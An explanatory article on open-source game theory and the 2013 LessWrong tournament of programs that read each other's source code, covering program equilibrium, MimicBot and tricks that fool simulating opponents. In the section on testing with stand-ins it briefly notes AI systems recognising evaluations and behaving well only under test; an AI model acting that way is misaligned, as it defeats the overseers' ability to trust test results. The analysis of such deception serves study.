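# Tournaments and experiments with game-playing programs that read each other's source code

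## Prisoner's dilemmas between programs that can read each other

An open-source prisoner's dilemma is a game between two computer programs, each of which receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. The players submit their programs and take no further part. Programmers have held tournaments of this kind since 2013, logicians have worked out matches between idealised programs, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers had language models write the programs or interpret them. The subject is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named this part open-source game theory in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They meant it to cover institutions as well as software, since a company that can read another company's bylaws before dealing with it is in a similar position.

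### The game

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, once and without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). With the payoffs that Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use, the game looks like this, with the first player's points first in each cell:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D |
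|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First player: D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A pair such as (D, C) lists the first player's move, then the second's. Exploitation means that one player defects while the other cooperates, so the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1.

Defecting earns 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation by one point, but two players who both follow this reasoning get 0 each when they could have had 2. Switching from C to D gains a player one point but takes three from the opponent, so when both switch, each ends up two points worse off.

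The argument for defecting compares a player's two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. This is reasonable when the players choose without knowing anything about each other, but not when they submit programs that read each other, because the opponent's move may then depend on the text of the submitted program. Against an opponent that cooperates with exactly those programs that cooperate with it, a program can get 2 by cooperating or 0 by defecting, but never 3 or −1. Defecting is still the dominant *move*, but DefectBot, the program that ignores its opponent and always defects, is no longer the dominant *program*.

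In Robert Axelrod's contests of around 1980, the entries met over repeated rounds and could react to each other's past moves, but had no access to each other's source code. *This class teaches me to not trust my classmates* (2015) copied this format in a classroom.

### Program equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the standard account of what changes when programs can read each other. He treated the choice of a program as the player's real decision. A pair of programs (p, q) is a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different program, given what the other has submitted. Formally, if U₁(p, q) and U₂(p, q) are the points the first and second players get, then no other program p′ gives U₁(p′, q) > U₁(p, q), and no other program q′ gives U₂(p, q′) > U₂(p, q). This is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, applied to the choice of programs instead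 of moves. The definition makes sense only if every pair of programs eventually returns moves, which Tennenholtz ensured by using a small language without loops and heavily penalizing faulty programs.

Two DefectBots form a program equilibrium in which each earns 0. A player who replaces one of them still faces an opponent that defects whatever it reads, so the replacement earns 0 if it defects and −1 if it cooperates. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium outcome, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

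Tennenholtz proposed a program that compares the two submitted texts, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and credited Howard and McAfee with having described it earlier. Two CliqueBots cooperate and score 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot defects and that player scores 0 at best. Neither player can gain by switching, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even when the game is played only once. This equilibrium is in one respect firmer than the pair of DefectBots, because a player who makes any change to a CliqueBot loses at least two points, while a player can swap a DefectBot for another program that always defects and lose nothing.

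This strictness is also a weakness. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that two CliqueBots defect against each other if one contains an extra comment, which has no effect on what the program does, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Both then earn 0. The mismatched pair is not an equilibrium, since either player could submit an exact copy of the other's text and earn 2. But a player who submits once, without seeing the other's text, can't know which of the many possible CliqueBots to copy.

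Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. Let each player's floor be the most that the player can secure when the opponent does its worst, which is 0 in the table above. Any pair of average payoffs that the players can reach by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, is the result of some program equilibrium, provided neither payoff is below that player's floor. Both players again submit the same program, which compares their texts and assigns each player a role. Suppose it has the first player always cooperate and the second cooperate half the time. The first player then averages 0.5 (half of 2 plus half of −1), and the second averages 2.5 (half of 2 plus half of 3). If either submits a different text, the other defects and the deviator gets at most 0, so this unequal outcome is also an equilibrium, as are infinitely many others. The theorem shows that access to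 source code makes cooperation possible between self-interested players, but it gives no reason to expect that two players who have never met will arrive at the same equilibrium, or at a fair one.

### Four ways to use an opponent's code

Comparing texts is the crudest use of source code. The program needs an exact copy of its own source, which it can get by being a quine, a program that can reproduce its own source code without reading it from a file. The comparison fails when two programs behave the same way but are written differently.

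A program can also choose its move by running its opponent. MimicBot runs the opponent against MimicBot itself and copies the opponent's move. This method needs a working interpreter and enough time. It fails when two such programs meet and simulate each other endlessly. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed the remedy that MimicBot uses, a small chance of cooperating immediately without simulating anything, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) lists as an advantage that the opponent's code need not be intelligible. A program can run a large neural network, for example, even when nobody can explain the network's output.

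A more demanding method is to search for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate, as FairBot does. The search needs a formal system for stating facts about programs and a limit on proof length so that it ends. It fails if the opponent is too opaque to prove much about, or if the limit is too low. Critch, Dennis and Russell illustrate the second failure with a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with DefectBot and earns −1, because the proof doesn't fit. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof, defects and earns 0.

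The newest method is to give the code to a language model and ask what the program will do, which fails when the model misreads the code. To measure how often that happens, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and the models as a group did worse on strategies that use randomness. Newer models may well do better, but they would still make some errors of this kind, which is unfamiliar in this field. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, observes that a model can still judge a program correctly after a change of wording that would defeat an exact comparison, but that it may reach a confident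 wrong answer about a cooperative opponent where a proof search would only find no proof.

The methods can respond differently to a program that always cooperates but carries the comment "this program always defects". CliqueBot defects because the program's text differs from its own. MimicBot runs the program, sees that it cooperates, and cooperates too. A proof search ignores the comment and can easily prove that the program cooperates. A language model might follow the code or be misled by the comment. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner stripped the comments from some versions of their test programs for this kind of reason.

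Two programs that read an opponent equally well may still treat it differently, because none of the methods determines how a program should use what it learns. For example, a program that has established that its opponent always cooperates can cooperate too, which gives each of them 2 points, or defect and get 3.

### High scores, safety and equilibrium

Three things that a contest might seem to measure are easily confused: which program earns the most points, which program no opponent can exploit, and which pairs of programs are in equilibrium. These can differ even in very small examples.

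A program's score depends on which other programs enter. Suppose two MimicBots, one DefectBot and one CooperateBot, which always cooperates, play a round robin, in which every entry plays every other entry once. Ignoring MimicBot's small chance of cooperating without a simulation, each MimicBot earns 4 points: 2 from the other MimicBot, 2 from CooperateBot and 0 from DefectBot. DefectBot earns 3, all from CooperateBot. If two more CooperateBots enter, each MimicBot's total rises to 8, but DefectBot's rises to 9 and it wins, because it earns 3 points from each CooperateBot while a MimicBot earns 2.

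Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if no possible opponent defects while the program cooperates, so this property does not depend on which programs enter a tournament. DefectBot is unexploitable because it never cooperates. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but neither program need score well. A lone CliqueBot in a field of MimicBots defects against all of them and they defect back, so it scores a total of 0, while a CooperateBot in its place would earn 2 from every match. A tournament can show that a program is exploitable if an entrant exploits it, but it cannot show that a program is unexploitable, because an opponent that would exploit it may not have entered. In his own experiments, Glass therefore uses a narrower definition, which counts a strategy as an exploiter only if it exploits some member of the pool under study.

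Equilibrium is a property of a pair of programs. CliqueBot is in equilibrium with its exact copy but not with DefectBot, because DefectBot's owner could switch to a copy of CliqueBot and raise their payoff from 0 to 2. CooperateBot is not in equilibrium with any program, because the best reply to it is to defect, and once the opponent defects, CooperateBot's owner does better by defecting too. CooperateBot would still tie for first place in a tournament where all the other programs were MimicBots.

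A prize for first place also changes what the entrants are trying to achieve. Under the payoff table, 4 points are better than 3, but an entrant who wants the prize has to score more than the others. The difference is clearest with only two entrants. (C, C) and (D, D) are both draws, so a player who cares only about winning has no reason to prefer one to the other, and the players no longer have the shared interest in cooperation that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

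With more entrants the conflict is subtler but does not go away. Suppose that A's author faces three fixed opponents. B exploits C whenever they meet, D is a DefectBot, and all other matches among these three end in mutual defection. The author of A is choosing between two programs. The first is a plain reciprocator, which achieves mutual cooperation with B and with C. The second contains a trick that fools B into cooperating while A defects, but C's program detects the trick and defects, so that A and C get 0 from each other. D gives nobody any points in either case. The totals, listing each entry's three matches in alphabetical order of opponent, are:

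| Entry | A reciprocates | A uses the trick |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 |
| B | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5 | −1 + 3 + 0 = 2 |
| C | 2 − 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| D | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |

A earns more points by reciprocating than by using the trick, but it finishes second instead of first, because reciprocating gives A one extra point and its closest rival three. The matches that B, C and D play among themselves are the same in both cases. The trick is therefore the better entry for an author who wants the prize rather than the most points.

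## The 2013 contest: rules, entries and scores

In the summer of 2013, Alex Mennen organised what seems to have been the first tournament of this kind. He ran it on LessWrong, a forum about rationality, decision theory and artificial intelligence, and received 21 entries. The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponent's code and moved at random. The scores are much weaker evidence than they appear to be that analysing the opponent's code had failed, though some participants and at least one later author drew that conclusion.

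### The rules

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a programming language in the Lisp family, and Mennen ran the functions in Racket, a version of Scheme. A function received its opponent's source code as its only input and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every program played one round against each of the others, which made 20 matches per program and 210 in all. Another forum member had offered a prize of half a bitcoin, then worth about 50 dollars, for the program with the most points.

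A Lisp program is itself a list, the kind of data that Lisp handles best, so a program can easily take its opponent's code apart, alter it or run it. Mennen also allowed random numbers, timers and threads (parts of a program that run side by side), but no access to files. A program that needed its own source, for example to simulate its opponent's move against it, therefore had to be a quine. One forum member found this needlessly complicated and suggested giving each program its own code along with its opponent's. Another objected that a program with its original source could easily tell when somebody was testing an altered copy of it, and Mennen kept the rule. Entrants could discuss their strategies in public but could not copy each other's code or contribute to more than one entry.

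The payoffs, with the first player's points first, were:

| | Second player: C | Second player: D | Second player: Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player: C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 2 |
| First player: D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| First player: Other | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

"Other" meant any result except C or D, such as a crash, a timeout or the word "Cooperate" written out. A program that failed in this way scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. Mennen wanted nobody to have a reason to let their own program fail or to make someone else's fail. He succeeded as far as points go, because failing always earned one point less than defecting, and a player who made an opponent fail got no more than if the opponent had defected.

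The scoring had a small gap. The prize went to the highest total, so a program could benefit from lowering a rival's score without raising its own. When two programs would otherwise defect against each other, one that makes the other fail still gets 1 point, but its rival gets 0 instead of 1. A forum member pointed this out before the deadline. Mennen replied that the effect would be small if enough people entered, and that a program that examined its opponent closely enough to be tricked was probably looking for a way to cooperate. At least one entrant, Quinn, still tried to deprive opponents of that point by using a deliberate delay.

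As with the previous section's payoffs, defecting gains a program one point, but here it lowers the opponent's score by two points instead of three. A program gets 2 points if its opponent cooperates, plus 1 point if the program itself defects. If *k* opponents cooperate with a program and the program defects *d* times, its total is 2*k* + *d*. Twenty rounds of mutual cooperation give a program 40 points, and twenty rounds of mutual defection give it 20.

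### The entries and their scores

The table gives the scores from Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013). A participant later reran the whole tournament 100 times with the same programs, and the last column gives each entry's average across those runs. Some entrants gave Mennen their own name or pseudonym, others the name of their program, and a few both.

| Entry | Type | Contest score | Average in the rerun |
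|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | random | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | random | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | random | 36 | 32.48 |
| itaibn | random | 34 | 28.42 |
| selbram | other | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | other | 34 | 34.37 |
| So8res, NateBot | other | 33 | 32.93 |
| Quinn | other | 33 | 37.08 |
| caa | other | 32 | 31.06 |
| Devin Bayer | other | 30 | 28.75 |
| Sean Nolan | CooperateBot | 28 | 26.06 |
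| Watson Ladd | other | 27 | 28.53 |
| Billy, Mimic-- | other | 27 | 29.62 |
| oaz | CooperateBot | 26 | 26.10 |
| Alexei | other | 25 | 27.21 |
| LEmma | other | 25 | 25.14 |
| nshepperd | other | 25 | 26.55 |
| CooperateBot | CooperateBot | 24 | 26.12 |
| skepsci | other | 24 | 24.94 |
| HonoreDB | other | 23 | 26.43 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | other | 20 | 24.24 |

About a fifth of the programs chose their moves at random. Those of rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT cooperated or defected with equal probability, Sy's defected with a probability of 80 per cent, and itaibn's did something similar with more complicated code. Three entries were CooperateBots. Nobody entered a plain DefectBot, although selbram's program, a variant of MimicBot with an extra check, defected in all 20 of its matches.

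The CooperateBots surprised several participants, since always cooperating seems an odd way to try to win a prisoner's dilemma. One entrant who submitted one explained that the public discussion before the deadline had been mostly about enforcing mutual cooperation and hardly at all about exploiting other programs. This entrant guessed that the other programs would cooperate with a CooperateBot but might fail to cooperate with each other. Another had written a mock tournament in Python using the strategies people had described, and a CooperateBot did well in it. This second entrant also wanted to give the other programs a baseline, and didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more elaborate. Both relied on what people said in public, but someone else remarked that the designers of exploitative programs had no reason to advertise them.

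In the contest, the three CooperateBots averaged 26 points, so about 13 of their 20 opponents cooperated with them. Only 7 cooperated with selbram's program, but it defected against all 20 opponents and scored 34 points. Defecting every time adds 20 points, so a program that always cooperates needs ten more cooperating opponents than a constant defector to match its score. The CooperateBots had about six more. The other entrants' programs therefore distinguished between the two to some extent, but not enough for constant cooperation to score as well as constant defection.

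The entries scored 29.4 points on average, slightly below the midpoint between the scores for universal defection and universal cooperation. If all 21 programs had always cooperated, each would have scored 40, one point more than the winner.

### How much was luck

The clearest sign of chance in the results is that the three CooperateBots scored 28, 26 and 24, although they always did the same thing. Some of their opponents made random choices, and a CooperateBot earned two more points whenever an opponent cooperated instead of defecting. The three bots had 14, 13 and 12 opponents cooperate with them, which spread them from eleventh place to joint eighteenth. Over the 100 reruns, their average scores were within 0.06 points of each other.

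The score of a program that chooses its move by coin toss depends on chance in its opponents' moves as well as its own. When two such programs meet, each gets 0, 1, 2 or 3 points with equal probability, which gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. Over 20 such matches, the standard deviation of the total is 5 points. If all 20 opponents instead had fixed moves, only the program's own tosses would affect the spread, and the standard deviation would be about 2.2. The real field was a mixture of the two. An opponent that runs a coin-tossing program once and bases its move on the result is in effect tossing a coin too.

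By comparison, three points separated first place from third, which is as much as a program can win or lose in a single match, and six points separated first from eighth. The programs of rpglover64 and THE BLACK KNIGHT were functionally identical but finished two points apart. Both averaged a little over 32 in the rerun, so luck had added about six points to one program's contest score and between three and four to the other's.

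Sy was lucky to score about four points more in the contest than she averaged in the rerun. Three of those points came from her own program's random draws and one from her opponents. One participant noticed that her program had cooperated only once, with selbram's. A program that defects 80 per cent of the time should cooperate about four times in 20 matches, and the chance that it does so at most once is about 7 per cent. With 19 defections, her 39 points imply that ten opponents cooperated with her. Her rerun average of 34.95 corresponds to 16 defections and about nine and a half cooperating opponents.

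Playing a single round per pair favours programs whose scores vary a lot, because a prize for first place rewards an unusually good result and doesn't punish an unusually bad one. With four random players entered, there were four chances of such a good result. BloodyShrimp thought this advantage was probably a large part of why people had entered random programs. If so, they had understood the contest well, even though their programs didn't analyse their opponents.

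### Whether analysing code had failed

In the rerun, Quinn's entry came first with an average of 37.08, followed by selbram's with 36.15. Sy's was third, BloodyShrimp's fourth and NateBot fifth. THE BLACK KNIGHT and rpglover64 fell to sixth and seventh, and itaibn to twelfth. All the programs in the top five except Sy's used the opponent's code in some way.

Averaging over 100 tournaments reduces the effect of luck to a tenth of what it is in a single tournament. If the standard deviation of a single total is at most about 5, the standard error is at most about 0.5 for each average and 0.7 for the difference between two averages. Quinn's lead of 2.1 points over Sy is three times this, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. It is less clear whether Quinn's program was really better than selbram's. Some programs also depended on timing, so their results could have changed if the rerun used a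 faster or slower computer.

The best programs in this field took their opponents into account, but that doesn't show that sophisticated analysis won. Quinn's program used its opponent's code mainly to pick out the three CooperateBots. It cooperated with them and defected against everyone else, which was meant to fool other programs that tested how it behaved towards a CooperateBot. The program in second place was designed to be more discriminating. Its author expected it to meet many variants of MimicBot and cooperate with them, but hardly any such opponents passed its check, and it never cooperated in the contest. Neither program did well by finding partners for mutual cooperation, which would be the most interesting achievement for the theory.

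The less successful programs also support the pessimistic view. In the rerun, the four random players averaged 32.0 points, more than the fourteen entries that were neither random nor CooperateBots, which averaged 29.5, and the CooperateBots, which averaged 26.1. Part of the reason is that several of the fourteen did not work as intended. The program by nshepperd crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran code, because Racket handled the command for running code differently in the contest than nshepperd had assumed. HonoreDB had trouble with portability and cut most of the logic out of an entry shortly before submitting it. The program that finished last seems to have judged opponents partly by whether certain words, such as "quine", appeared in their code. These are failures of analysis in a sense, but they mostly show what people manage to write for a small prize in a language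 that many of them barely knew.

The other entries mattered more than the bugs. By the formula, seven programs had cooperated with selbram's constant defector. One participant examined them and found that all but two, Sy's and HonoreDB's, would always cooperate with a plain DefectBot as well, so any defector could exploit the other five. A DefectBot entered in place of selbram's program would have scored 3 points against each of these five, an average of 2 against each fair-coin player and 1.4 against Sy's program, and at least 1 against each of the remaining twelve. Its total would have averaged at least 32.4 points, about as much as the fair-coin players averaged in the rerun.

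A program with no randomness and no analysis would therefore have done about as well as the programs that came second and third. This suggests that the random players gained more from defecting than from being unpredictable. Comparing Sy's program with the fair coins supports this. Her program defected six more times per tournament, which is worth six points if the opponents treat both programs alike. Its higher rate of defection led between one and two fewer opponents to cooperate with it, which reduced its lead in the rerun to 2.7 points.

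Unpredictability helped in one respect. As selbram explained, a program that runs a random opponent may see it cooperate and then cooperate itself, only for the opponent to defect in the real match. Several participants said they would have tested for random behaviour if they had expected so much of it, and one predicted that random programs would be crushed in a second tournament. If the fourteen other programs had all recognised the random players and defected against them, Sy's program would have profited only from the CooperateBots and the other random players, and would have averaged about 25 points instead of 35. A fair-coin player would have averaged about 18, less than the 20 points it could get by always defecting against opponents that always defect.

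This is an untested prediction about programs that nobody had written at the time. Selbram noted that a few entries did have ways of dealing with random opponents, but still failed to beat the random players in the original contest because the random players scored more against the rest of the field. BloodyShrimp made a similar point, that the entries were few and quick to defect, which gave clever programs little chance to benefit from being clever. One run of a contest with 21 entries can't settle how useful the ability to read code is in general. It might be much more useful in a field with more working MimicBots and fewer exploitable programs, or less useful if better programmers used it mainly to deceive each other.

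Glass still repeated the simple version of the story in 2026, writing that attempts at analysis had failed so thoroughly that the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code. But the people who wrote those three programs had decided to ignore the code before any matches were played. They may have expected analysis to fail, lacked the time to learn Scheme, or wanted a program whose score would vary. Their success in one tournament doesn't show which, and the rerun shows that the same three programs would usually have lost to at least some of the programs that did analyze their opponents' code.

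### What the entrants wanted to change

The most popular proposal was to play every match several times and add up or average the results. This would have reduced the effect of luck without turning the game into a repeated prisoner's dilemma, since programs would have had no access to the earlier rounds. The rerun showed that this was practical with 21 entries, although all 100 tournaments took a day.

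Repetition does not fix a lopsided field, so other proposals addressed the field itself. Some participants wanted the organiser to announce in advance that a CooperateBot, a DefectBot and a RandomBot would be added to the pool. Entrants would then know a few of their opponents for certain, and the three bots' scores would provide a baseline for the rest. Others wanted to keep the 2013 programs in the pool for the next contest, or to run several generations in which only successful programs survive, so that a program could not keep succeeding by exploiting weak opponents. Another suggestion was to have programs play against themselves, because a program that can't cooperate with its own copy deserves fewer points. With these payoffs the change would have been minor, since a program would have gained 2 points from the extra match if it cooperated with itself and 1 point if it defected.

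Scheme had also put many people off, and Racket's timers, threads and large library made other people's programs hard to analyse. In a detailed list of proposals, one person suggested banning timers and threads, allowing only a handful of library functions such as random numbers, and perhaps replacing Scheme with a restricted form of Python that more people could write. BloodyShrimp agreed with most of the list but wanted to keep a restricted Scheme, which is easier for programs to analyse. The same person who wrote the list also asked whether a language with only primitive recursion would help, since every loop would have a limit fixed before it started and every program would be certain to finish. The objection was that a program in such a language cannot run arbitrary other programs written in it, and many entrants had wanted to run their opponents. Another participant suggested accepting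 pseudocode from people who could design a strategy but not program it.

One participant proposed a more radical change because of Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as always cooperating. The participant suggested either hiding the source code and letting programs only run each other, or letting entrants attach statements about their programs with proofs that the organiser's software could check. Skepsci replied that the theorem was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because a program can still prove things about a particular opponent, especially if the opponent's author has made this easy.

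Some people also complained that only first place won a prize, and one participant suggested instead rewarding every entrant according to their score with something unlimited, such as forum points. nshepperd, whose program had crashed, asked for the software for running the matches to be published before the deadline so that entrants could test their programs under the same conditions.

Mennen was rather disappointed with how the contest had gone. He said he would run another if he found rules that made it easier to write effective programs, but he had made no progress on this and thought the participants' suggestions were either unlikely to help or hard to implement.

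## Running the opponent's code, and how programs were tricked when they did

The most direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it, and many of the 2013 entries did this. In Scheme, one short expression can use `eval` to turn the opponent's source code into a working function and call that function with some source code as input. In the comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, selbram pointed out that this method works even on code that reaches a simple decision in a roundabout way, because such code still returns C or D when it runs.

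A simulation reliably predicts an opponent's move in the real match only if the opponent gets the same input in both, runs under the same conditions and doesn't choose at random. Most of the tricks in the 2013 contest worked because one of these assumptions was false, and some programs were tricked by accident.

### How a chain of simulations ends

Suppose program A runs program B on A's source code to find out what move B will make against it. If B is a CooperateBot, it returns C at once. But if B works the same way as A, it runs A on B's source code, which runs B again, and so on. Each run has to wait for the next one to return a move, so neither program ever moves. In the 2013 contest, both would have used up their ten seconds and scored 0.

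A timer can stop the regress, but the programmer must still choose which move the program returns when time runs out. One participant proposed running the opponent repeatedly for nine and a half seconds and then copying its more frequent move, but soon withdrew the idea. Such a program would never finish its first simulation when playing a copy of itself.

A participant called solipsist posted a better solution, MimicBot. In simplified pseudocode, with ε (epsilon) standing for a small probability, it is:

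```
MimicBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: return C
    otherwise:
        me = MimicBot's own source code
        return whatever opponent(me) returns
```

Two MimicBots always cooperate with each other. Each copy in the chain cooperates with probability ε without running anything. Once one of them does, it returns C to the program that ran it, which also returns C, and so on back to the start.

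Let L be the average number of program runs in a chain, counting the first MimicBot's own run. The first run always happens, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another, from which the expected number of runs is again L. So L = 1 + (1 − ε)L, which gives L = 1/ε. With ε = 0.01, the value selbram used in 2013, a chain takes 100 runs on average, and about one chain in 150 takes more than 500. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* lists these potentially long running times as a weakness of the method. If only one of the two programs has a chance of stopping, the chain still ends, but it takes about twice as many runs.

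The method fails with more than two players. Cooper and colleagues point out that if each program runs two others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is almost two when ε is small, so the number of running programs can grow without limit. They solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many levels of simulation there will be. Each program removes at least one number from the front of the list before passing it on, so the programs it runs are always closer to the end. A simulated program can't detect how many levels are above it, so it can't detect that it is being simulated.

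Oesterheld published the two-player version in *Robust program equilibrium* as ε-grounded FairBot. The post by solipsist seems to be older than any of the sources Oesterheld credits in that paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) defines the program more exactly. Each program receives its own source code and its opponent's, so it needn't be a quine, and it makes random choices by reading a list of random bits. With ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates immediately if the first three bits are all 0, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result.

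### Why neither player gains by switching

In the payoff table from the first section, a player gets 3 points if the opponent cooperates and loses 1 point by cooperating. Suppose that some program cooperates with MimicBot with probability *p*. MimicBot runs this program on the same input that it receives in the real match, so the simulation also returns C with probability *p*. MimicBot therefore cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and the other program's average payoff is

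3[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] − *p* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*.

If ε is below 2/3, this increases with *p*, so the best reply to MimicBot is to cooperate for certain, which earns 2 points. A second MimicBot does that, so neither player can gain by submitting a different program, and the pair is in equilibrium. If ε is exactly 2/3, every reply earns 2 points and the pair is still an equilibrium. Above 2/3, MimicBot cooperates so often without checking that the best reply is to defect every time, which earns 3ε. Oesterheld gives the same limit, using payoffs that are one point higher in every cell.

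The limit depends on the payoffs. In the 2013 contest an opponent's cooperation was worth only 2 points, so the average payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*p* and the limit is lower, at 1/2. In 2013 solipsist gave this figure and remarked that a chain could be as short as two runs on average.

DefectBot exploits MimicBot with probability ε. With the first section's payoffs, DefectBot earns 3ε on average and MimicBot loses ε. A lower ε reduces this loss but makes the chains longer. At ε = 0.1, the average chain is ten runs, and DefectBot earns 0.3 points on average, compared with 2 for a cooperative program.

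All of this assumes that the opponent behaves the same way in the simulation as in the match. A theorist can stipulate this, but the 2013 entrants had to write code that achieved it.

### Testing the opponent on a stand-in

The rules of the 2013 contest included a sample entry that avoided the regress in a different way. It ran the opponent against a CooperateBot and cooperated if the opponent did. The chain stops there because a CooperateBot doesn't run its opponent's code. But this test shows only how the opponent treats a CooperateBot, and the opponent may treat the sample entry differently. A program that cooperates with CooperateBots and defects against everyone else will defect against the sample entry while the sample entry cooperates.

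Duclaux and colleagues point out that, in general, a player who knows which inputs the opponent uses for testing can behave well on those and do anything on the rest. Testing therefore deters bad behaviour only if a program can't distinguish a test from the real interaction. They mention AI systems that recognise evaluations as an example of this problem. HonoreDB tried to guard against detection in 2013 by disguising the code of the DefectBot that his entry used as a stand-in.

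Quinn's entry was designed to exploit testers of this kind and cooperated only with the three CooperateBots. Its 17 defections were worth 17 points under the scoring formula in the previous section, so its contest score of 33 means that eight opponents cooperated with it. These were the three CooperateBots and five others, which it exploited. Its rerun average of 37.08, the highest of any entry, corresponds to ten cooperating opponents, including seven that it exploited.

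Quinn's entry finished 0.9 points ahead of selbram's program, which came second in the rerun with an average of 36.15. If selbram's program defected as consistently in the rerun as it had in the contest, that average means about eight opponents cooperated with it. Quinn's entry came out ahead because it won the cooperation of two more opponents. This gained it almost four points, more than the three it gave up by cooperating with the CooperateBots instead of exploiting them.

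These extra points most likely came from entries that tested their opponents on a CooperateBot or something similar. BloodyShrimp, whose program also exploited several of these entries, was surprised at how many there were. Quinn had expected DefectBots and was annoyed to find three CooperateBots, since without them the policy of cooperating with CooperateBots would have lost Quinn no points. Quinn's policy was also good only in a field with few working MimicBots. A MimicBot would have run Quinn's program and copied its defection, whereas two MimicBots playing each other would have earned 2 points each.

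Another entrant used the sample test for a different deception. Before the deadline, somebody posting as wubbles announced a program that would cooperate only with opponents that cooperated with CooperateBot. After the contest, another participant reported that the program had applied this test in reverse, defecting against those opponents. The program was apparently Watson Ladd's entry. Quinn later named that entry as the kind of program that cooperating with CooperateBots was meant to fool. However, another participant's remark about how Ladd's entry would have treated a particular opponent fits the announced version better than the reversed one.

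If the report was right, the announcement misled anyone who designed a program to pass the test. Quinn's program got 1 point from this opponent because it cooperated with CooperateBot, and would have earned 3 if it had defected against CooperateBot. The drawback of the reversed test is that a program using it cooperates with every DefectBot. Ladd's entry came eleventh in the rerun, so whichever version he submitted did not do very well.

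### Opponents whose copies differ from the original

A MimicBot must run its opponent against an exact copy of itself, or the result will show how the opponent responds to a different program. Several participants planned to relax this requirement. The entrant So8res described a ladder of programs in which a program of rank 0 cooperates and a program of any higher rank runs its opponent against a program one rank below its own. The sample entry has rank 1. These programs always finish because the rank drops by one at each step, but an opponent's author who knows the rank can prepare for it. A cautious author might therefore have the program pick its rank at random at the start. The copies it sends to its opponent already have a rank, so they don't need the code for picking one and may be shorter than the original.

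BloodyShrimp's entry was designed to exploit this change in length. BloodyShrimp described the trick only briefly, but it is possible to work out what should happen against the sample entry. When the sample entry chooses its move:

1. The sample entry runs BloodyShrimp's program against a CooperateBot.
2. BloodyShrimp's program runs the CooperateBot, which cooperates, and so it cooperates as well.
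3. The sample entry cooperates.

When BloodyShrimp's program chooses its move:

1. BloodyShrimp's program measures the sample entry's code, writes the length into a copy of itself, and runs the sample entry against this copy.
2. The sample entry runs the copy against a CooperateBot.
3. The copy finds that the code in front of it no longer has the recorded length, and defects.
4. The sample entry therefore defects in the simulation, and BloodyShrimp's program defects in the real match.

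BloodyShrimp's program gets 3 points and the sample entry gets 0, although each only copied behavior from a simulation. A program that sends exact copies of itself doesn't change in length, so the trick doesn't affect it and BloodyShrimp's program can cooperate with it.

BloodyShrimp had thought of this early in the contest but worried that other programs would exploit it in turn. The description of the ladder changed BloodyShrimp's mind, because it seemed likely to produce many programs with random ranks and shortened copies. Hardly any such programs appeared, and the victims were mostly simple testers like the sample entry.

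According to BloodyShrimp, only one opponent exploited the program, and it did so by chance. Together with the contest score of 34, this implies that at least nine opponents cooperated with BloodyShrimp's program and that it exploited at most six of them. The trick's length check also caused some of the program's mutual defections. Others were with opponents that decided on odd grounds, such as the words in its code. The program cooperated with the three CooperateBots. Exploiting them would have gained it three points, but it would then have failed the test that made the simple testers cooperate.

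selbram's program also looked at its opponent's copies, but for the opposite reason. It was a MimicBot that cooperated only if its opponent could reproduce its own source code exactly. An opponent that passes this check is probably a MimicBot too. As selbram intended, CooperateBots, random players and other programs that don't seriously simulate their opponents would fail it.

The check was much stricter than necessary. HonoreDB explained that a quine's first copy often works like the original but isn't identical to it, perhaps because of formatting, and that only the later copies are identical to each other. A working MimicBot can therefore fail the check.

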